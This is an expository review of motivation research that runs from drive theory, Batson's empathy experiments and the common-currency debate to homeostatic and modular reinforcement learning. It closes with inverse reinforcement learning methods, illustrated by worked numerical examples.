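The zoologist Robert Hinde made the general case against single drives in two papers from 1959 and 1960. He pointed out that different measures of what was supposedly the same drive often correlated poorly. He also thought the idea of a single drive discouraged research. A biologist who attributes all of a bird's nest-building to one drive may never ask why the bird starts gathering grass, why it switches to weaving, or why it stops, although these can have different causes.

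Hinde's second paper criticised theories that treat a drive as a kind of energy. Konrad Lorenz, for example, compared it to liquid that collects in a reservoir until the animal releases it by acting. On this view, an animal stops drinking because the act of drinking has used up the energy. Experiments on thirst count strongly against this explanation. *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* (2019) describes animals that kept drinking when the water they swallowed ran out through an opening in the gullet before it reached the stomach. Putting water directly into the stomach, however, stopped the drinking.

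Hinde's criticism is less damaging to intervening variables in general, because a researcher who finds that one state is not enough to explain the behavior can try two. Physiologists have done this with thirst. Salt draws water out of the body's cells, while bleeding reduces the volume of the blood, and both make a rat drink. But a rat that has lost blood volume also develops an appetite for salty water, which would make things worse for a rat that has had too much salt. Offering a choice between plain and salty water therefore reveals a difference that a single bottle of plain water would not.

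*General Principles of Motivation*, a section of a psychology textbook, applies the same reasoning to the brain. Hunger and the sex drive can't depend on exactly the same neurons, because then they would always rise and fall together. They may still share some neurons, such as those that make an animal more alert.

*Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004), a review by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, assesses many ideas about motivation, including intervening variables, reservoir-like drives and set points. His later review, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), concludes that theories of incentives have largely replaced the older theory that animals act to reduce unpleasant drives. An incentive is something in the world that attracts the animal, such as the taste or smell of food.

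Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which food bypasses the mouth. An ordinary meal both reduces hunger and tastes good, so it can't show which of these an animal is after. Food delivered through a tube into the stomach reduces hunger without being tasted. Berridge describes hungry rats that walked slowly to a place where milk would go straight into their stomachs but ran to a place where they could drink it. In another study, rats that had to press a lever for food delivered to the stomach earned only about 30 per cent of their normal calories. Reducing hunger seems to motivate rats, but much less than eating does.

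People can even want a reward without enjoying it. Berridge cites an experiment in which people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions of the drug and chose them over salt water, although the dose was too low for them to feel any effect. If their objective had been pleasure, they would have had no reason to prefer the cocaine.

### Batson's experiments on helping

The psychologist Daniel Batson used the same method to study why people help each other. Helping usually ends both the other person's suffering and the helper's distress at watching it. Someone who helps may therefore have either result as an ultimate goal, with the other as a means or a side effect. According to psychological hedonism, only the helper's own feelings can be an ultimate goal. To test this, Batson needed a situation in which the two goals would lead to different acts. If people can easily walk away, leaving is an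 easier way than helping to end their own distress. But it doesn't achieve their goal if they ultimately want the other person to be better off, because the suffering will continue after they leave.

In an experiment published in 1981, Batson and his colleagues had 44 female students watch what they believed was live video of another young woman, Elaine, receiving electric shocks during a memory task. Elaine was acting, and the video was recorded. Half the students had agreed to watch only the first two of up to ten rounds, so they could soon leave. The others had to watch all of them. To vary empathy, meaning feelings such as sympathy and compassion, the researchers used a questionnaire that Elaine had supposedly filled in, which made her values and interests look either very similar to the student's own or very different. After the second round, Elaine explained that a childhood accident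 with an electric fence made the shocks especially hard for her to bear, and the experimenter asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave students a pill with no active ingredient. They told some that it would make them feel warm and sensitive, and others that it would make them uneasy. The first group would tend to attribute their sympathy to the pill, and so see their reaction to Elaine as mainly distress. The second group would tend to attribute their distress to the pill, and so see their reaction as mainly empathy.

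| Students who offered to take Elaine's place | Easy to leave | Hard to leave |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| First experiment, high empathy | 91% | 82% |
| Second experiment, mainly distress | 33% | 75% |
| Second experiment, mainly empathy | 83% | 58% |

Making it easy to leave greatly reduced helping among students with little empathy, as we would expect if they mostly wanted to end their own discomfort. It did not reduce helping among those with more empathy. Each percentage comes from only 11 or 12 students, so the apparent increase from 58 to 83 per cent amounts to three people and probably means little. The contrast between the two groups is large, though, and appeared in both experiments.

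The design assumes that leaving ends the distress, but an empathic student might expect to keep thinking about Elaine at home. In 2009, Stocks, Lishner and Decker tested this by telling some participants that they would soon forget about a person in need and others that they would remember. Participants who felt a lot of empathy were willing to help even when they expected to forget.

### Sadness and oneness

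Robert Cialdini and his colleagues proposed a different selfish motive in 1987. Empathy with a suffering person makes people sad, and most people have learned that doing a good deed cheers them up, which leaving the room would not do. Empathic students who only wanted to feel less sad would therefore have helped Elaine whether or not they could leave, so Batson's results don't distinguish this motive from concern for Elaine.

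To separate the two motives, experimenters had to give people another way to feel better or convince them that helping would not improve their mood. Cialdini and his colleagues gave some participants money or praise before asking them to help. In another experiment, they told some participants that a drug had temporarily kept their mood from changing. Empathic participants helped less in both cases, as the sadness theory predicts.

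But an unexpected reward may also distract people from the victim and so reduce empathy itself. Batson and his colleagues avoided this in 1989 by telling participants that something would soon improve their mood whether they helped or not. Empathic participants still helped just as often. Dovidio, Allen and Schroeder (1990) separated the motives another way. They led people to feel empathy for someone because of one particular problem, then let them help with either that problem or a different one. Any good deed should relieve sadness, but empathy increased helping only with the problem that had aroused it.

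Empathic people might also help in order to feel proud of themselves. If so, they should be disappointed when somebody else solves the problem first. But in a 1988 study by Batson and his colleagues, they were just as pleased when somebody else solved it as when they did.

Cialdini's group offered a second alternative in 1997. People feel empathy mostly for those they are close to, and closeness also gives them a sense of oneness, in which they see part of themselves in the other person, so by helping they may in a sense be helping themselves. Participants imagined a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative in trouble, and reported their empathy, their sense of oneness and how much they would help. Once the researchers adjusted statistically for oneness, empathy no longer predicted how much they said they would help.

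This result is hard to interpret because empathy and oneness both increase with closeness, so adjusting for oneness may also have removed much of the effect of empathy. The participants were also only imagining what they would do. In experiments published the same year, Batson and his colleagues instead varied empathy directly, by asking people either to imagine how a student in need felt or to remain objective. Empathy increased helping whether or not the student belonged to the participant's own group, and a sense of merging with the student did not explain the effect. But in 2002 Cialdini and his colleagues again reported that empathy had no effect of its own once they adjusted for oneness and unpleasant feelings.

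A larger, preregistered online experiment by McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) supported Batson's side. Empathic concern predicted how well people supported a distressed stranger, while overlap between self and other did not explain it. The study also found a problem with the instructions usually used to vary empathy. Compared with giving no instructions, asking people to remain objective reduced their concern, but asking them to imagine how the other person felt did not clearly increase it. Many earlier experiments may therefore have compared ordinary concern with suppressed concern, rather than heightened concern with ordinary concern.

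Batson concluded in a 2011 book, after more than 30 experiments, that empathy produces a desire for another person's welfare as an end in itself. Philosophers who have reviewed the work are more cautious. In 2010, Stephen Stich, John Doris and Erica Roedder thought that Batson had made major progress and refuted some selfish explanations, but had not settled the question. There is strong evidence that people who feel empathy don't help only to escape their own distress, and fairly good evidence that they don't help only to relieve their own sadness. The dispute about oneness is harder to resolve because it is partly about what counts as helping oneself.

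Testing selfish motives one at a time also leaves a logical gap, because a person may have more than one. If sadness and guilt would each be enough to make an empathic student help Elaine, the student will still help when an experimenter removes only one of them. The experimenter would have to remove both at once for the same student and see whether the student still took Elaine's place.

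## Are competing drives combined into one quantity before an agent acts?

A rat that is both hungry and thirsty cannot eat and drink at the same time. In 1975 the biologists David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued that when activities exclude one another in this way, the animal must at some stage compare its tendencies to perform them. Hunger and thirst reflect different deficits, so the comparison requires a common scale, which they called a common currency. In 1986 John McNamara and Alasdair Houston proposed that the natural scale is expected future reproductive success. On this scale, a meal is worth more than a drink if it adds more to the animal's prospects of leaving offspring. How much each adds depends on the animal's reserves, the predators nearby and what the animal will do afterwards.

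McNamara and Houston described which choices natural selection should favour, and an animal can make those choices without calculating anything about offspring. The claim that an animal internally converts every need into one quantity before acting is stronger than theirs.

Because an animal has only one body, it needs some way to settle which activity wins, but this doesn't show that it combines its drives into one quantity. A fixed rule such as "drink if water reserves are below half, otherwise eat" would also work. *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) describes how a swarm of honeybees chooses a new nest site without any bee working out what each site is worth. Sites differ in about 20 ways that matter to bees. A scout checks three or four of them, not very accurately, and advertises the site if it seems good enough. The sites then compete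 for supporters, and each gain in support helps a site attract more.

If an agent has only two needs, an observer can't tell from its choices whether it compares them on a common scale or follows a rule that doesn't use one. If more hunger never makes a rat less inclined to eat, and more thirst never makes it less inclined to drink, then for each level of thirst there is some level of hunger at which the rat switches to eating. The observer can therefore always express thirst as the hunger needed to outweigh it and call that a common currency.

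The idea that an agent compares its needs on a common scale can be tested with three needs. Suppose a rat is at the switching point between eating and drinking after 6 hours without food and 4 without water. After 4 hours without water in a room at 5°C, it is at the switching point between drinking and huddling for warmth. On a common scale, all three needs are equally strong, so after 6 hours without food in the same cold room, the rat should be at the switching point between eating and huddling. If the rat instead used a separate rule for each pair of needs, that point could be anywhere. The test assumes that cold doesn't change how thirsty the rat is.

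*The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) adds an argument from efficiency. Without a common scale, an animal has to store the trade-off between each pair of goods separately. For 20 goods, that means storing 190 trade-offs instead of 20 values. If one food stops being nourishing, the animal has to revise 19 trade-offs instead of one value. Evolution is therefore likely to produce a common currency, though it would also be likely to produce simple rules that work well enough.

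### Distance from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, show how a common currency for bodily needs could work. They treat the body's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity, such as energy, water or temperature. The set point is the ideal condition, and drive is the distance from it:

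D = (Σ |set point − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m), summed over all the regulated quantities

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces this distance:

reward = D(before) − D(after)

The exponents n and m control how heavily large deficits count. With both set to 2, D is the straight-line distance. In Hull's theory, drive multiplied the strength of habits, but here it determines how rewarding each outcome is, and the animal learns from those rewards.

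Suppose the set point is 100 for both energy and water, and an animal has 80 units of energy and 60 of water. Its distance from the set point is √(20² + 40²) = 44.72. Ten units of food would reduce this to √(10² + 40²) = 41.23, so the food is worth 3.49. Ten units of water would reduce it to √(20² + 30²), so the water is worth 8.67 and the animal drinks. The table also gives values for an animal that has already drunk, and for dry food that supplies 10 units of energy but uses 5 of water.

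| Energy, water | 10 units of food | 10 units of water | Dry food | Choice between food and water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 60 | 3.49 | 8.67 | −1.38 | Drinks |
| 80, 90 | 8.22 | 2.36 | 4.33 | Eats |

The same function therefore produces both choices. The animal is equally short of energy in both rows, but food is worth more than twice as much in the second because thirst no longer accounts for most of the distance. Keramati and Gutkin cite many experiments in which one strong need suppresses interest in satisfying another. The dry food is punishing for the thirsty animal, which fits Verplanck and Hayes's results with thirsty rats.

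The model works only if the animal discounts later rewards. Without discounting, the rewards along any path add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. One animal's distance might go from 40 to 10 and stay there for two more steps, while another's goes from 40 to 60, stays at 60 for a step, and then falls to 10. Both collect a total of 30, although the second spends longer in danger. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first still collects 30, but the second collects only −20 + 0.81 × 50 = 20.5. Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with discounting, the policy that collects the most reward also keeps the discounted total of deviations lowest.

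This explains some behaviour that Hull's theory could not. In one experiment, animals received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. A drive that responds only to a present deficit would not produce this early warming, but an agent that learns from later changes in distance will accept a small deviation now to avoid a larger one.

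Animals also respond to the taste of food and drink before their bodies absorb any of it. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that an animal uses taste to estimate how much an outcome will reduce its distance from its set point, and that this estimate determines the reward. In an experiment they simulate, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach, although both reduced their thirst. To explain overeating, they add a bonus to the reward for very tasty food, which makes the simulated animal settle above its set point. An observer who saw only the level at which the animal settled could not tell this bonus from a higher set point.

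In the simplest version of the model, with straight-line distance and equal portions, reducing the larger deficit always brings the larger reward. This conflicts with the behaviour of Richman and colleagues' mice, which did not simply serve their larger need. Adding a penalty for switching might account for the mice's long runs, but then the animal would no longer be minimising only its distance from a set point.

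### Signs of a common scale in the brain

If the brain puts rewards on one scale, animals should be able to trade very different rewards against each other. In the 1990s Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover let rats choose between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a brain region that rats will work hard to have stimulated. The rats took the sugar when the stimulation was weak and switched to the stimulation as it became stronger, which suggests that both rewards enter the same comparison. They also preferred sugar and stimulation together to the same stimulation alone, but this is weaker evidence because any animal that likes both rewards would prefer two to one.

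Evidence in people comes mostly from brain imaging. In 2012, Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher combined data from 13 studies and found a part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the front of the brain, where activity rose with the value people placed on several kinds of reward. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, a 2023 review, describes a study in which activity in this region tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for a look at attractive faces. In *Common Sense in Choice* (2018), Shuster and Levy had people choose between a safe option and a lottery presented either visually or aloud. A classifier trained on brain activity from the visual trials could decode the value of the spoken lotteries, and vice versa.

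A more valuable reward also attracts more attention. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) points out that studies using only rewards can't separate value from salience, which is how much something matters, whether good or bad. Studies need punishments as well, because a large loss has high salience but low value.

Hayden and Niv raise further doubts about the orbitofrontal cortex, a neighbouring region just above the eyes that many researchers regard as the main site where the brain represents economic value. In an early study, neurons there responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Those responses look like the result of a comparison, whereas a common currency should be an input to it. Hayden and Niv acknowledge that some later recordings found more stable responses.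 But some neurons in the region fire less as value rises, and most show no relation to value. When an experiment uses only a few rewards, neurons that simply identify each reward could appear to track value by chance.

They propose a stricter test. If neurons encode value on an additive scale, two pictures that each promise 0.1 millilitres of juice should together produce the same response as a different picture that promises 0.2. They knew of no experiment that had run this test. Shizgal's rats preferred a combination to one of its parts, but that preference would not be enough, because the test requires the quantities to match.

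Even a perfect match would not show that the activity causes choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) reports that electrical stimulation of the orbitofrontal cortex can bias choice, but that damaging or inactivating it has had conflicting effects. One negative result is *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), while Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa conclude that the region helps compare values in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022). These results don't rule out a common scale, since other regions also carry value signals and might take over.

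### Choosing without computing value

Hayden and Niv argue more broadly that the brain may not need to compute value when it chooses. An agent can learn a policy directly, by strengthening actions that turn out better than expected and weakening those that turn out worse. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The agent may end up giving them strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always takes the third action, which is one of the two best, but its strengths don't show that the fourth is equally good or that the second is better than the first.

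A 2015 experiment by Palminteri and colleagues gives some support to this idea. People learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. When later offered the worse winning option and the better losing option, they tended to choose the losing one. If the first wins €1 a quarter of the time and the second loses €1 a quarter of the time, they are worth 25 cents and −25 cents on average, so a person who had learned values on one scale would choose the first. Someone who had learned only which option to choose and which to avoid would make this mistake, but so would someone who had learned each option's value relative to the average of its pair. The result is therefore evidence against a scale that stays fixed across situations, but is less informative about whether people compute values at all.

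People also use shortcuts such as the priority heuristic, in which they compare options on the most important attribute and move to the next only if the difference is too small to decide. Someone choosing a flat this way may never combine rent, size and location into an overall value.

Sripada replies that both methods still depend on a common currency, though at a different stage. An agent that learns a policy directly must register how good the results were, and if some actions bring food and others safety, one reward signal has to cover both. People also seem to learn from experience which shortcuts are worth using, weighing accuracy against time and effort. Sripada cites experiments in which a model that learned the value of each shortcut predicted people's choices of strategy better than simpler models.

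This is a good reply to the claim that the brain can do without a common currency. Hayden and Niv themselves accept that reinforcement learning presupposes a common scale for rewards in some sense. The reply is weaker as an argument that the brain combines needs before each act. Sripada defines a common currency as a scale that represents how much better one option is than another, which the strengths 0, 0, 1 and 0 do not do. Sripada also concedes that a person using a shortcut does not choose directly by overall value. So on both sides' accounts, an animal could have learned what to do by using a common currency and no longer use that currency when it acts.

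### Wanting and liking

Even if a single scale governs choice, it need not measure enjoyment. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the pull of a reward or a cue for it, from "liking", the pleasure reaction to getting it. He separates both from cognitive desire, the everyday sense of wanting, which involves having a goal in mind. "Wanting" depends heavily on the brain's dopamine systems. Experimenters can assess "liking" in rats from their facial reactions, since rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food and will starve unless fed, but they still lick their lips normally at the taste of sugar.

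"Wanting" can also change without the person noticing any change. In an experiment Berridge describes, people saw happy or angry faces too briefly to be aware of them. Their reported mood didn't change. But thirsty people who had seen happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those who had seen neutral faces, and were willing to pay much more for it. Angry faces had the opposite effect. The faces made no difference to people who weren't thirsty. An observer who recorded only how much people drank and were willing to pay would probably conclude that those who saw happy faces were thirstier or liked the drink better.

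Economists infer utility from choices, so at best they recover the ranking that controlled those choices. Berridge argues that in addiction, "wanting" can become strong enough to diverge from what a person consciously desires. Someone may sign up for treatment in the morning and buy the drug in the evening after walking past the dealer's house. No single ranking of "take the drug" and "abstain" fits both acts unless the observer includes the sight of the dealer's house in the description of the options. The person could still be choosing on a single scale of "wanting", but an observer could not infer from it what the person enjoys or would choose on reflection.

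### A separate learner for each need

One way to test whether combining needs is useful is to compare agents that handle their needs differently. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated agents on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. An agent had an internal level for each resource, which began at 0.5, had a set point of 5, and fell by 0.004 at every step unless the agent found more. The agent could see only the squares immediately around it and had one lifetime of 30,000 steps to learn.

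The single-value agent had one neural network, which learned from the fall in combined distance, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model. The modular agent had four smaller networks, each of which learned only from changes in its own resource level. Every network estimated the value of moving in each direction. The modular agent added up its four estimates for each direction and usually moved in the direction with the highest total. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

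The single-value agent did better when it began with a long period of random moves, lasting up to 10,000 steps. The modular agent did as well or better with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between its modules makes it explore. When the need for water draws the agent across the grid, the food network also learns about places it would not have led the agent to visit.

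At step 15,000 the researchers fixed one internal level at 20, far above its set point. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single-value agent's control of them deteriorated and did not clearly recover. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a longer study by the same group, confirmed that modular agents do better at exploration and in changing environments, and found that they also coped better as the number of needs grew.

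The disturbance test's result may depend partly on the formula for distance. Dulberg and colleagues set n to 4 and m to 2, so the single-value agent's drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the deviations. If one other level is 1 unit from its set point and moves to 0.9, the reward is normally 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. With the fixed level 15 units away, the same improvement earns only about 0.0008, because the fixed level's deviation dominates the sum. Each module's reward depends only on its own deviation, so it stays at 0.19. A single-value agent that simply added the four squared deviations would avoid this problem. The experiment therefore compares two objectives as well as two designs, and some of the modular agent's resilience may come from its objective.

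Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars showed in 2003 that adding up separately learned values can lead an agent to make worse choices than it otherwise could, because each module estimates an action's value as if that module alone would control all the agent's later actions. The modular agent did better in these simulations despite this problem.

The modular agent still uses a common scale, because it adds the modules' estimates before it moves. It combines its needs when choosing an action, rather than when learning as the single-value agent does. Suppose the modular agent's food network rates left, middle and right at 3, 2 and 0, and its water network rates them at 0, 2 and 2.5 (ignoring its other needs). The totals are 3, 4 and 2.5, so the agent goes to the middle, which neither network rates highest. If the network with the strongest preference determined the move alone, the agent would go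 left.

An experimenter could test whether an animal combines its needs by offering it compromises like this. Richman and colleagues' mice chose the same spout in long runs, which looks more like one need controlling behavior for a while, but a third spout with a mixture of food and water would have tested this more directly.

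## How do algorithms work out an objective from behaviour?

An observer can look for the single reward function that best accounts for an animal's behaviour, whether or not the animal combines its needs. An algorithm for this takes a model of the environment, usually a Markov decision process, and a record of behaviour. It returns a reward function under which that behaviour is good.

Researchers in three fields arrived at this problem separately. In 1964 the control engineer Rudolf Kalman asked when a rule for steering a system is the best one for some measure of cost, a problem engineers call inverse optimal control. Given a control rule, they either find a cost function that it minimises or show that none exists, as Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd explain in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (2011).

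In 1987 the economist John Rust studied how Harold Zurcher, maintenance manager at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace bus engines. Each month Zurcher could pay for a new engine or keep running the old one at a rising cost, and Rust estimated the costs that best explained when he replaced engines. Economists call this kind of model a dynamic discrete choice model. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain reward functions for machines.

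### Linear constraints

Ng and Russell began with an observer who knows the agent's whole policy. Suppose a corridor has three squares: a nest, a middle square and a water spout. A mouse can step left or right, but it always steps right. If it steps into an end wall, it stays where it is. The rewards for each moment on the three squares are n, m and w, and the discount factor is 0.9.

1. Calculate the value of following the policy from each square. At the water, the mouse stays for good and collects w + 0.9w + 0.81w + …, which is 10w. From the middle the value is m + 9w, and from the nest it is n + 0.9m + 8.1w.
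2. For each square, require that stepping right leads to a square at least as valuable as stepping left does. Oh's lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* show why this is enough: the reward for the present square is the same whichever way the mouse steps, so it cancels out.
3. Simplify the three requirements:

n ≤ 0.1m + 0.9w (at the nest)

n + 0.9m ≤ 1.9w (in the middle)

m ≤ w (at the water)

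The policy is optimal exactly when all three conditions hold. The unknowns enter linearly, as in Afriat's inequalities for purchases, so standard software can find solutions. One solution is a reward of 1 for water and 0 elsewhere. Another is a reward of −1 for the nest and 0 elsewhere. A reward of 0 everywhere is also a solution, because it makes every policy equally good.

Ng and Russell therefore added a second criterion to choose among the solutions. It favours rewards that make departures from the policy lose more reward, but penalises large rewards. In the corridor, the losses from one wrong step on each square add up to 3.42w − 1.62m − 1.8n. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this total is highest when water is worth 1 and the other squares −1. With a penalty of 2 for each unit of reward, positive or negative, the best solution is 1 for water and 0 for the others. The mouse behaves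 identically in both cases, so whether the analyst infers that it dislikes the nest depends on the penalty the analyst chose.

### Matching feature counts

It is often easier to do something well than to state its reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that they can drive but could not confidently write down how a good driver weighs speed against distance from other cars, staying in lane and so on. Their method requires only a list of such features, each a number that describes a state, and the assumption that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The feature counts of a policy π are the discounted totals of the features that it accumulates on average:

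μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

Here φ(s) lists the features of state s, and γ is the discount factor. The value of a policy is then w · μ(π), where w is the list of weights. Two policies with the same feature counts have the same value under any weights, so a learner that matches an expert's counts does as well as the expert without knowing what the expert wants. The algorithm works towards such a match:

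1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature counts.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is small enough, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

The learner then picks one policy from the collection at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end. The probabilities of picking each policy are set so that the learner's average feature counts are close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds needed grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

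Two agents can have the same average feature counts and still behave very differently. Suppose a mouse makes ten visits to its spouts in every session, alternating between food and water. A learner could toss a coin at the start of each session and make all ten visits to one spout. Ignoring discounting, both average five visits to each spout per session, so they do equally well under any weights on food and water. If the mouse also values variety, the features omit part of its objective, and the learner will do worse than the mouse by the mouse's own standards. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may not recover the expert's reward function. This limitation matters little for building a self-driving car, but it is a serious problem when the aim is to find out what the mouse wants.

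### Maximum entropy

Many mixtures of policies match the same feature counts, and Abbeel and Ng gave no reason to prefer one. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads probability over paths as evenly as the counts allow. It therefore builds in no preference between paths beyond what the features require. When the agent's actions have certain results, the answer has a familiar form:

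P(path) = exp(θ · f(path)) / Z

Here f(path) contains the path's feature counts, θ contains the weights, and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. The formula is the Boltzmann rule applied to whole paths, with β absorbed into the weights.

To find the weights, the algorithm raises the probability of the observed paths step by step. The gradient, which gives the direction of each step, is a subtraction:

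gradient = observed feature counts − expected feature counts

Suppose a mouse has three paths to water, which cross 0, 1 and 2 brightly lit squares. In ten runs it crosses five lit squares, an average of 0.5 per run. With a starting weight of 0, each path has a probability of one third in the model, so the model's average is 1. The gradient is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the algorithm lowers the weight. At a weight of −0.5 the model's average is 0.68, which is still too high. At about −0.83 the average is 0.5 and the gradient is zero. The three paths then have probabilities of 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12, and each extra lit square multiplies a path's probability by 0.43.

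A real environment has too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues calculate the expected feature counts in two passes. The backward pass starts at the destination and finds, for each state, the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all paths onward, reusing the sums for the states that come next. Ratios of these sums give the probability of each action. The forward pass starts where the agent starts and uses those probabilities to work out how often the agent is expected to visit each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and adding up the results gives the expected feature counts.

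### Bayesian inference

The methods so far return one reward function or one policy, even when the evidence is thin. In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir instead calculated how probable each reward function is, given the behaviour. Bayes' theorem combines how well a reward function predicts the behaviour with its prior probability, which is how plausible it was beforehand:

P(reward | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward)

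Imagine a mouse that may be heading for water or for its nest, with equal probability at first. It comes to a series of junctions where one branch is better for reaching water, but both are equally good for reaching the nest. A Boltzmann-rational mouse might take the water branch with probability 0.8 if it wants water and 0.5 if it wants the nest. After it has taken the water branch three times:

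P(three steps | water) = 0.8³ = 0.512

P(three steps | nest) = 0.5³ = 0.125

odds = 0.512 / 0.125 ≈ 4.1 to 1

P(water) = 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.125) ≈ 0.80

If the mouse takes the other branch at the fourth junction, the odds that water is the goal are multiplied by 0.2 / 0.5 and fall to 1.6 to 1. Under Ng and Russell's constraints, that one step would rule out water.

The result depends on what the observer assumes. An observer who initially thought the nest four times as likely as water to be the goal would be almost undecided after three steps towards water. One who expected a more careful mouse, which takes the better branch 95 per cent of the time, would reach odds of 6.9 to 1 in favour of water from the same three steps.

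Nobody can do this sum directly when there are thousands of possible reward functions. Ramachandran and Amir used a random search that makes a small change to the current reward function, recomputes the best policy, and checks how well the new function explains the behaviour. The search always accepts a more probable function and sometimes accepts a less probable one. In the long run, it spends time on each function in proportion to that function's probability.

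According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir found that Ng and Russell's earlier criterion picks the most probable reward function, given a prior under which most rewards are likely to be close to zero. The penalty in the corridor example is therefore equivalent to a prior belief that most squares do not matter to the mouse.

### Noisy steps or noisy paths?

Ramachandran and Amir apply the Boltzmann rule to each action, while Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy method applies it to the whole path. Suppose a road forks. The left branch goes straight to the destination and the right branch forks again, making three equally good routes. A driver who chooses step by step takes the left route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Under maximum entropy, each route has a probability of one third.

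Ziebart and colleagues regard the step-by-step result as a flaw, because routes with equal rewards should be equally likely and the step-by-step probabilities can change when the driver makes the return trip. But making such routes equally likely can also give odd results. If the two right-hand routes differ only in which side of a parked van they pass, the van raises the chance of turning right from a half to two thirds. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) describes several corrections that transport researchers use for overlapping routes.

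Ziebart and colleagues compared the models on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each road segment by its type, speed and number of lanes, and each turn by its direction. They fitted the models to a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from each trip's start and destination.

| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
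|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Widest margin over other routes | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Boltzmann rule at each step | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum entropy did best, and the differences were statistically significant, but its lead over the step-by-step rule was small. Assuming that drivers take the fastest route already predicted most of the distance they drove. Much of the models' success therefore comes from being given the road map and the destination, and the learned preferences improve the predictions modestly.

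### What economics and machine learning share

Rust's method for the bus engines, the nested fixed-point algorithm, has the same overall structure:

1. Guess the cost of a new engine and how running costs rise with mileage.
2. Solve the Bellman equation to find the value of keeping and of replacing an engine at each mileage.
3. Convert these values into choice probabilities with the Boltzmann rule.
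4. Calculate how probable the guess makes Zurcher's actual decisions, improve the guess, and repeat.

Step 2 is slow when there are many states. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller sped it up by estimating the choice probabilities directly from how often people made each choice in each state. The algorithm uses these estimates to represent the agent's future behaviour, so it does not have to solve the whole problem again for every guess.

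The resemblance to maximum entropy is exact under the right assumptions, even though the economists' model explains irregular choices by rewards hidden from the observer and the machine-learning model by a bonus for the entropy of the policy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that if the hidden rewards follow a particular bell-like distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and the bonus has the matching size, both models satisfy the same equation:

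Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[log Σ exp Q(s′, b)]

Here Q is the value of action a in state s, r is its immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the sum runs over the actions b available in s′. An ordinary Bellman equation uses the value of the best next action instead of the logarithm.

Suppose two actions are available next, each with a value of 1. The logarithm of their summed exponentials is 1.69, so having both actions available is worth 0.69 more than having only one. In the economic model, the agent gains this 0.69 on average because it can take whichever action has the better hidden reward. In the machine-learning model, 0.69 is the entropy bonus for choosing each action with equal probability. The two models predict the same behaviour, so we can't distinguish them using any record of states and choices.

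The choice of interpretation matters when someone uses the result. Suppose a driver takes the slower of two roads one day in five. An economist's model implies a hidden reason, such as a parcel to collect, in which case a navigation app that always sent the driver down the faster road would make the driver worse off on those days. If the slower road was just a mistake, the app would help. Tran and colleagues warn that entropy can represent hidden differences in utility, limited precision or a device the modeller has added, and that these interpretations lead to different predictions when conditions change.

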